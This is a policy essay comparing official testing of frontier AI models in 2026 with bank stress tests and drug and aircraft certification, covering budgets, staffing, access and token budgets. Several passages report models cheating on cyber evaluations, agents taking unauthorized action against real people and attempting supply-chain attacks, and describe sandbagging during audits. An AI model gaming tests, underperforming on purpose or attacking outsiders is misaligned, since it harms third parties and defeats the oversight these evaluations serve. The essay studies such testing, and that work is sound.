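The banks had understated their non-performing assets. The €136 billion added 18% to the total they had reported, and about €55 billion of it came from applying the same definition to every bank. The earlier European tests had compared banks that defined bad loans differently.

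The capital shortfall was ten times the one found in 2011, though the standards and the group of banks were different. Analysts at two big investment banks had predicted no shortfall, so investors learned something new from the review. The prospect of the review may have achieved more than its findings. Before it, banks took more than €200 billion of measures to strengthen their balance sheets, including €60 billion of new shares, and 12 of the 25 banks that fell short had already raised enough to close the gap.

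The scenario still left out deflation, which was politically convenient. When a journalist asked why, the ECB's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, answered that "we don't consider that deflation is going to happen". Preventing deflation was the ECB's own job, much as preventing defaults had been the aim of European governments in 2011. Two months later, euro-area prices were slightly lower than a year earlier. Reading loan files cannot make up for a scenario that leaves out what officials are reluctant to imagine, and it doesn't stop bank runs either. Spain's Banco Popular passed in 2014 and collapsed in 2017 after depositors withdrew their money.

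### Should regulators publish their models?

Banks and some economists argue that secret models make stress tests arbitrary. A bank finds its requirement hard to predict and can't point out mistakes in equations it has never seen. Outsiders can't check the work either, and they can't check the US government's tests of AI models because the criteria are unpublished. For much the same reasons, OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the agency's model "can't be a black box".

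The usual reply is that banks will adjust their holdings to suit a model they can see. Suppose a published model projects that hotel loans will lose 5% in a recession and office loans 2%, but office loans would actually lose 6%. A bank with $100 billion of hotel loans could replace half of them with office loans. Its projected losses would fall from $5 billion to $3.5 billion, while its actual losses would rise from $5 billion to $5.5 billion. The bank would need less capital despite taking more risk, and if many banks did the same, they would all get into trouble at once.

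The evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exploited the published model is weak. Frame and colleagues say only that disclosure would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model measured badly. They make a much stronger case that publication kept OFHEO from updating the model. The Fed's new commitment to seek comments on major changes to its models carries some of the same risk, although the Fed, unlike OFHEO, does not depend on Congress for its budget.

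Keeping a stress test's models secret may also protect the test less than defenders of secrecy hope. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the losses the Fed projected in 2013 and 2014 for banks that took both tests. The two sets were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could learn a good deal about its next result from its last one without seeing the Fed's models. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more varied scenarios, because predictable results provide little new information.

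This is consistent with the banks' complaint that their requirements are volatile. If three banks' projected losses go from $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion to $12 billion, $24 billion and $36 billion, the two sets of losses are perfectly correlated, even though each bank's losses have risen by a fifth. Requirements also depend on projected income, which can change separately. The tests still informed investors. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found unusually large share price movements and trading volumes at tested banks when the Fed published its results.

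The case for publishing results and data is therefore stronger than the case for publishing every equation in advance. Investors could use the EBA's figures on government bonds to correct for a bad scenario, and banks could do little to exploit them. Publishing the equations lets outsiders find mistakes, and Frame and colleagues could rebuild OFHEO's test only because OFHEO had published its equations. But those equations had been public for years before the companies failed, and outside scrutiny did not lead OFHEO to update the model.

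## How governments test frontier AI models in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the official testing of frontier AI models. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Companies give them early access voluntarily, so the quality of a test depends partly on what the company chooses to share. The European Union has stronger legal powers, but companies do not need its approval to release a model either.

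### Staff and money

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million. According to Transformer, CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

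The loan explains why published comparisons of the two budgets differ. AISI's budget is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, nearly six times CAISI's budget with the loan and nearly nine times its budget without it. Transformer reports the first ratio. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which is close to the second.

AISI's budget would pay for about 31 standard drug reviews at the FDA's own estimate of their cost, and CAISI's $15 million would pay for about five. AISI also spends money on research and grants, so only part of its budget goes to testing.

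The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if CAISI had spent $10 million a year for two years solely on these evaluations, they would have cost less than $500,000 each on average, under a fifth of the cost of a standard drug review. The total may include both thorough evaluations and quick checks, without distinguishing between them.

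AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI probably has a few dozen technical people. In a team that small, a few departures can remove most of the expertise on one kind of danger. ABC News reports that people have left CAISI. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

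### From access to result

A pre-release test begins when the developer gives the government access to the model. NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or no safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). If an ordinary version refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguards worked against that request, but not whether the model is able to carry out the attack. Someone who later finds a way around the safeguards could discover that it is. Testers therefore need both versions, and the developer decides whether they get them.

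Developers can withhold much more. The June 2026 executive order requests access to models but does not mention training data, the company's own test results or the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participating companies will face more probing questions on such matters, but they have no duty to answer. AISI says its work with developers gives it privileged access to their methods, but this access also depends on their cooperation. The FDA, in contrast, can demand the records of individual patients.

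No public rule in either country guarantees testers a minimum number of days. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American review may be too short to identify the risks.

In December 2024, the two institutes published a detailed account of one such test, of OpenAI's o1 model (NIST, 2024). The American team measured hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges in which the model has to break into a system or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers connected the model to an "agent", software that lets it run commands, see what happens and try something else. They gave it repeated attempts, scored the results and reviewed the transcripts.

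Scores from so few tasks are imprecise. If a model solves 18 of 40 challenges, its score is 45%, but its success rate on similar challenges could plausibly be from 30% to 60%. Another model that solves 14 may be just as capable.

Reading the transcripts helps testers find out why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and problems with the model's tools. Such faults can make a model look weaker than it is. A model that can solve 60% of tasks will score only 48% if a fifth of its runs break down for technical reasons. Many transcripts run to dozens of pages. At 30 pages each, 6,390 transcripts would fill about 190,000 pages, so testers need software to do most of the reading.

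Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the challenge was meant to measure, although the shortcut may be worrying in itself.

Testing can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says that more work remains. An FDA statistician can't hurt a patient by re-running a trial analysis, but a model being tested for hacking ability can harm outsiders unless the test facility contains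 it, and secure facilities add to the cost of each test.

The results go first to government and the developers. CAISI shares its work with a task force of experts from across the US government, and both institutes give feedback to developers. AISI publishes some of its findings, and developers mention some in the documents they release with their models. CAISI also published evaluations until the administration stopped it from doing so in June 2026.

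### How the test budget changes the result

AISI showed that tests can badly underestimate what a model can do when they let it use few tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how its researchers varied the token budget, the number of tokens a frontier model could use on a task before being stopped, from small to very large. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates the study to July 3.

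A model can use a larger budget for one long attempt or many shorter ones. A long attempt gives it time to notice mistakes and change its approach. With many attempts, if each has a 10% chance of success and they are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one in ten succeeds.

The study covered seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. In AISI's own set of hacking challenges, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own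 work. In hacking, for example, a model can try an attack and see whether it succeeds.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI's researchers compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. They found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. For example, AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

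AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of a hacking task (in human working time) that the model can complete 80% of the time:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Estimate for the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Such a difference could reverse a safety decision. Suppose a government considers a model dangerous if it can reliably do a hacking job that would take an expert eight hours. Testers with the smaller budget would find that the best models can do only two-hour jobs and would clear them, while testers with the larger budget would find that the same models can do 14-hour jobs and would refuse them.

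Real attackers may well use the larger budget of 50 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that costs $250, which is very little for an attacker with a valuable target. Testers have to pay for many more runs. Ten attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks would cost up to $195,000 with the larger budget and less than $10,000 with the smaller one. If CAISI had to pay the full $195,000, one set of tests on one model would use about 2% of its annual appropriation.

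Small token budgets also make progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If time horizons appeared to double every four months in a small-budget test, a trend 60% steeper would mean they doubled every two and a half months.

AISI has some interest in showing that good testing is expensive, but some of its evidence comes from public benchmarks that other researchers can run themselves. The bigger limitation is that AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software, so the study provides little evidence about other dangers. Even in those two fields, individual tasks varied widely, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

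The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens, so 50 million is not a safe upper limit either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping when a model's score levels off can be a mistake, because a limit on time or on the number of steps can also cause a plateau. AISI now tests models with several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result.

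### The American rules, April to August

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach. On May 5 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms. Later that month the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, removed a section of its website describing the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

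The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 gives the government 30 days with a model. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text in the Federal Register, and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says instead that they come before public release. The trusted partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it. The public may have to wait longer, but the order does not require any gap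 between release to these partners and public release.

The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. Even with the full 30 days, CAISI would need about 45 people working on a single model to match the staff hours of an average drug review.

The order is also narrow because it covers only models that pass a classified threshold for cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements with developers. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

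Ten days later, on June 12, the administration went much further than the order by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the government's action as a ban on foreigners using it. In practice, the general public also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality.

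CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the ban to a struggle for influence among senior officials and business leaders. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Both models were available again by July 1, according to Conner.

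OpenAI also began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after release. The Center for American Progress is also very critical, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials may well have had good evidence of danger, but the public has not seen that evidence, or what changed between June 12 and July 1 to make the models acceptable. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it at least gives the company a list of what is wrong.

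The halt to CAISI's publications came the same month. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on June 30 asking them to let the center publish again. He argues that its reports help American researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models such as DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

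The halt was not quite complete, because in late July AISI posted on its website a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That may well be correct, but the US government would also be happy to see it published. If an agency publishes only welcome findings, readers cannot learn much from its silence about other models. In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but did not publish that either.

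### Who tests first, and who the testers answer to

In September the secrecy began to affect Britain's AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

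There is a reasonable argument for testing in sequence. If a model can find serious flaws in American government software, officials may want to fix them before more organizations get early access, because each one adds some risk of a leak. But if the developer does not move its release date, each day the Americans take leaves AISI one day less for its own tests.

A second team is most useful when it works separately. If each team catches 60% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. The real gain is probably smaller, because AISI and CAISI share methods and may miss the same things. Still, AISI has more staff and money than CAISI, so a policy that keeps models from AISI excludes the better-equipped tester.

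The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had plenty of expertise but no right to see the models, so it lost and regained access within a few weeks without any change in British law or its own abilities.

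The day after the Telegraph's report, news broke of a change at CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office became public in early November.

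A White House official defended the plan by pointing to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since CAISI tested Anthropic's model in June but then had little influence over what happened to it.

However, Cairncross has a stake in the test results. His office made the September request to keep models from AISI, according to Politico, and he took part in the first White House discussions of how to respond to Mythos. An official who has already argued for blocking or releasing a model has a reason to prefer results that support that choice. He could influence the results without changing any numbers, for instance by deciding which models the center tests first or when it has done enough testing. FDA reviewers faced a similar problem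 when political appointees selected drugs for priority vouchers, but the FDA still has to publish its main review documents when it approves a new active ingredient.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 law, gives regulators powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It applies to general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2026.

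The Commission can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

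These powers resemble the FAA's authority over aircraft already in service more than the FDA's authority over new drugs. A company can release a model before the Commission has even started to evaluate it. The Commission will probably evaluate a model only after somebody notices a problem.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they meet the law's requirements. Its safety chapter suggests at least 20 working days as adequate time for most evaluations. This guidance covers tests that developers run or commission, so it does not guarantee the AI Office 20 days with a model before release.

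Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the European and American periods are almost the same length. But the European figure is a suggested minimum for evaluators, while the American figure is the maximum requested of developers. Both are short compared with the ten months of a standard drug review, though AI companies release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs.

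The strongest legal powers and the strongest public testing team currently belong to different governments. The Commission's powers make it harder for a developer to hide bad results, but the Commission would need testers as skilled as AISI's to make good use of access to a frontier model and find problems.

### What a test result claims

AISI's published results mostly describe what models can do. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that usually require at least ten years of experience. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Other results describe how models behave. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than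 earlier OpenAI models.

Findings like these can help someone decide whether to release a model or how to defend a network, but they are not judgments of safety like an FDA approval or an FAA certificate. To judge safety from a measure of ability, someone would also have to decide how much ability is too much, how well the safeguards work, and who is likely to misuse the model.

In its work on transcripts, AISI warns that it may not always draw out a model's full abilities, and that a pass rate alone cannot show whether the model would solve more tasks with better tools or prompts. Bugs in a test can also make a model look less capable than it is. A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a 14-hour attack clearly has that ability, unless it cheated, whereas one that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens.

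A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a low-budget test would reveal that ability only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 41%.

The classified American process only sorts models by their hacking ability, so it does not produce a pass either. Developers can still release models above the threshold, which qualify for early government access, and models below it may be dangerous in ways unrelated to hacking. So when a developer announces that AISI or CAISI tested a model before release, readers learn only that government experts had some access to it. Neither institute has published a standard that a model must meet to pass.

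## What resources a credible AI finding would need

American testing of frontier AI has less to work with than the three older regimes on almost every measure:

| Measure | New drug (FDA) | New airliner (FAA) | Large bank (Federal Reserve) | Frontier AI model (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 to 12 person-years for each new active ingredient | About 96 person-years on the Boeing 787, plus Boeing's delegated staff | Unpublished today; about 1.5 person-years per bank in 2009 | Probably a few dozen technical people for all models |
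| Access to data | Records of individual patients, and inspections | Company documents and test flights; since 2020, companies must disclose safety-critical details | Records of individual loans, which banks must file | The model; the developer decides about the rest |
| Time | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | No deadline; almost five years for the 737 MAX | 25 weeks from the balance-sheet date to the results | Up to 30 days |
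| Standard of evidence | "Substantial evidence" of benefit, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Published rules, including a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Capital above 4.5% of risk-weighted assets in a published scenario | A classified threshold for hacking ability, and no pass mark |
| Legal power | Can refuse approval | Can refuse a certificate or ground aircraft | A poor result raises the bank's capital requirement | None |

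### Which shortages caused the failures

Too few hours of work cannot explain the 737 MAX crashes, the deadliest failure considered here. Engineers and test pilots spent over 110,000 hours on certifying the plane, 14 times the FDA's average for a new drug, and made 297 test flights, according to FAA testimony reported by Aviation Today (2019). The FAA's acting head told an earlier hearing, also covered by Aviation Today, that the agency took part in 133 of those flights, some of which included tests of MCAS. But the FAA's certification engineers lacked an accurate account of how MCAS worked. Steve Dickson, who ran the FAA after the crashes, told senators that Boeing had provided "incomplete and fragmented information", according to FreightWaves' *Senators blast FAA ‘stonewalling’ 737 MAX investigation*. He also admitted that the FAA had made mistakes in its oversight.

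The banking failures had other causes. The Irish banks passed their stress tests because nobody checked their loan files, and Dexia passed because no scenario included a government default. OFHEO had the data and the time to update its model of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but lacked the independence to do it. Supervisors found the main problem at Silicon Valley Bank but were slow to act on it. Only the drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines suggest a plain shortage of time, and economists at the agency dispute that evidence.

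This list probably understates the importance of staff. Most of these agencies had enough people to do the basic work, so they failed in ways that more people would not have prevented. An agency with a few dozen testers could fail earlier, simply because nobody had time to run the right test.

In the better reviews, the agency checked the evidence itself instead of relying on the company's summary. FDA statisticians can re-run a trial's analysis from the patient data, the FAA made its own findings when it cleared the redesigned 737 MAX, and the European Central Bank's reviewers examined the files of 119,000 borrowers. Each agency also had a standard to apply and could act if the company did not meet it.

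### What money can and cannot buy

Money can pay for testers, computing power, secure buildings and a second team to check the first, but it cannot provide independence, a right to demand data or a published standard. If Congress tripled CAISI's budget, developers could still withhold their training data and the White House could still stop the center from publishing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that status did not prevent a request that its staff report informally to a White House office.

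Extra staff cannot make up for poor access. Suppose the evidence a developer shares contains signs of only half of all serious problems, and testers notice 60% of those signs. They would catch 30% of the problems. Hiring enough people to notice 90% of the signs would raise the detection rate from 30% to 45%. Full access with the original staff would raise it to 60%, and full access with the extra staff would raise it to 90%.

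Money can help with access, though, by paying for security. A developer has good reason to withhold its model's weights from an agency if foreign spies could steal them there. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore proposes a government computing facility that is cut off from other networks and can withstand attacks by hostile states. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Securing it is the difficult part, and the memo warns that existing data centers are not secure enough. The memo also asks the government to study whether it needs new legal powers, such as subpoenas or a right to test models.

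### A staffing estimate

The FDA's records of staff time offer a rough way to estimate the size of an AI testing agency. The FDA's average review of a new active ingredient takes 7,849 staff hours, so the same amount of work on one AI model would take about 45 people working full-time for 30 days. Twenty such reviews a year would take about 75 full-time staff. At $350,000 per person, those staff would cost about $26 million a year, not including computing power, test building and support staff. The $350,000 figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which multiplied a high federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone.

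The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Staff for 20 reviews a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do half the work | 38 | $13 million |
| Same hours as an average drug review | 75 | $26 million |
| Rushing the work adds two-thirds to the hours | 126 | $44 million |
| 12 person-years per review, the high estimate for a drug | 240 | $84 million |

The estimate of 75 could easily be too low. FDA staff check evidence that the company has already produced, at a cost of $30 million to $150 million per pivotal trial. AI testers often have to produce their own evidence by designing tasks, running them and working out why a model failed. A shorter deadline may also add work. The FDA assumes that cutting a review from ten months to six multiplies its cost by 1.67, and the research it cites supports multipliers from 1.48 to 2.35. Cutting a review from ten months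 to one would presumably raise the cost further.

It could also be too high. AI agents can run tests and do a first reading of the transcripts, though people still have to check the agents' work, especially if the agents run on a model similar to the one under test. Some of the work on one model also carries over to the developer's next model. (The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too heavily on an earlier approval.)

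Seventy-five people is also only an average, and models do not arrive at regular intervals. With 20 reviews a year of 30 days each, the agency would have an average of 1.6 models under review at a time. If release dates were random, it would have more than two about 23% of the time and more than three about 8% of the time. Three full teams would need 135 people. If rival developers tend to release models close together, the peaks will be higher.

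The FDA can plan for its workload because reviewers record how they spend their time. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) found that the agency's forecasts of the staff it needs for drug review have been within 10% of the actual figure every year since 2021. An AI agency that recorded its hours in the same way would soon have a better guide to its staffing needs than drug review figures.

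### What clean test runs establish

The 3/n rule, which limits what test flights can prove, also applies to AI tests. If a model does nothing dangerous in 300 runs, testers can be 95% confident that it would do something dangerous in fewer than about 1% of similar runs. After 3,000 runs with no dangerous behavior, that limit falls to about 0.1%. At $250 per run, the price assumed earlier for 50 million tokens, 3,000 runs would cost $750,000.

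A rate of 0.1% can still be far too high. If people gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could do something dangerous 1,000 times a day. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate could be no higher than about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need about 58,000 clean runs to show it. At $250 each, those runs would cost more than CAISI's annual appropriation.

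These limits assume the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model handles each task the same way every time. Their 3,000 runs then provide little more information than 30 would, enough to rule out only rates above about 10%. And if the testers use weak prompts or tools, more runs will repeat the same mistake. A larger budget therefore needs to pay for more varied tests as well as more repetitions.

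### How the published estimates compare

Stein and colleagues, whose study of nine auditing regimes suggested hundreds of public employees, reached that figure in two ways. They first counted the federal staff who audit other American industries, then scaled those numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. Aviation implied 600 to 900 people and medical devices 100 to 200. Cybersecurity at nuclear power plants implied 1,250 to 2,000, while the oversight of credit ratings implied fewer than 30. (Their finance cases did not include bank stress tests.)

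The range is so wide that the answer depends mostly on which industry AI resembles. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much auditing is needed. If AI companies earned ten times as much, this method would require ten times as many auditors, even if the companies released no more models. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough approximations and accept that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

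The other method was to ask specialists how many people each kind of test would need if the risks were high. Eleven replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. For each of the four most demanding kinds of test, such as having weapons experts probe the model, the estimate was 10 to 100 people working for a month. All four together would take about 3 to 33 person-years per model, or 67 to 667 full-time equivalent staff for 20 models a year. The estimate of 75 based on drug reviews is near the bottom of that range.

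IFP instead listed the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI and estimated the cost of the staff needed for each. It talked to AI evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at places such as AISI. A "limited" center that could run basic tests on the main dangers would cost $26 million a year. That happens to equal the cost of 75 reviewers, but it would pay for fewer because it also has to cover standards, computing power and support staff. An "equipped" center that could do every job on the list would cost $84 million.

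The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, so building a good test can cost more than using it. IFP expects finished tests to go many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, because a test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones pass nearly all of it.

IFP also budgets only about $5.7 million for computing power, an addition of 8% to staff and overhead costs. On the earlier assumptions, one large-budget set of hacking tests could cost $195,000. Running it on 20 models would use about two-thirds of that budget on a single danger.

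The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a bigger center with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee. The secure computing facility probably accounts for part of the difference from IFP's figures. The center would also do its own safety research and give the president emergency warnings about AI threats.

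Most of these estimates are between about 70 people and a few hundred. Their agreement is only limited evidence that a team of this size would be enough, because both American proposals use AISI as a point of comparison, and none of the three includes an estimate of how many dangerous models a team of 50 or 200 would catch. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure is not much use for planning, since testing one model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

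### Four levels of assurance

A budget alone does not tell outsiders how much to believe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link the depth of a review to the claims it can support. They designed the levels for outside auditors of AI companies, but the levels suit government testers too:

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a claim | Rough cost |
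|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model from the outside, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, auditors found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, past incidents and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
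| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

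At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot see from outside the model. They can catch obvious dangers, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test, and check that the company released the model they examined. A company could still hide a training run from them.

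Auditors at AAL-3 could expect to catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical government would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were extremely high. AAL-4 is for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year. It gave 2027 as a possible date for the higher levels if heavy investment began soon. It recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

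No experiment has shown that an AAL-2 audit catches more than an AAL-1 audit, and the paper says the costs are very uncertain. Some of its contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the proposal. But the framework fits the older failures well. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis for the MAX, and Europe's regulators let the Irish banks estimate their own losses. In both cases, regulators relied on the company's account, as AAL-1 auditors do, while the public took the results as much stronger assurance.

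The American limit of 30 days is long enough for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2, no matter how many people the government hires. Testers could partly solve this by starting earlier, as the FDA does when it discusses trial plans with a company years before the company applies for approval. AI testers could examine a developer's records and safety procedures between releases, then spend the 30 days on whatever is new about the model.

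The work would also have to continue after a finding is issued. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its safeguards can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the version and conditions it covers, and to lapse when those change. The estimate of 75 full-time-equivalent staff does not include the people needed to monitor these changes.

### Public, private or in between

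Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. They therefore recommend that public bodies help run the most critical tests of AI models, and that standard tests and audits of company procedures be left mostly to private firms under public supervision. The pattern does not prove that what governments do works. Aviation ranks near the top for government involvement, but Boeing's employees made many of the findings on the MAX.

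Private auditors can often hire faster and pay more than a government agency, and competition encourages them to improve their methods. But when the developer pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their income. That limit would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. A firm with six clients paying equal fees and no other business would get 17% of its income from each.

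Brundage and colleagues want to replace direct payment of auditors by the companies they audit, and would require another source of funding at AAL-3. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both public testers and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees, much as the FDA funds drug review. Fees would leave the industry some influence over the terms, but a developer could no longer reward an auditor for a favorable finding or switch auditors after an unfavorable one.

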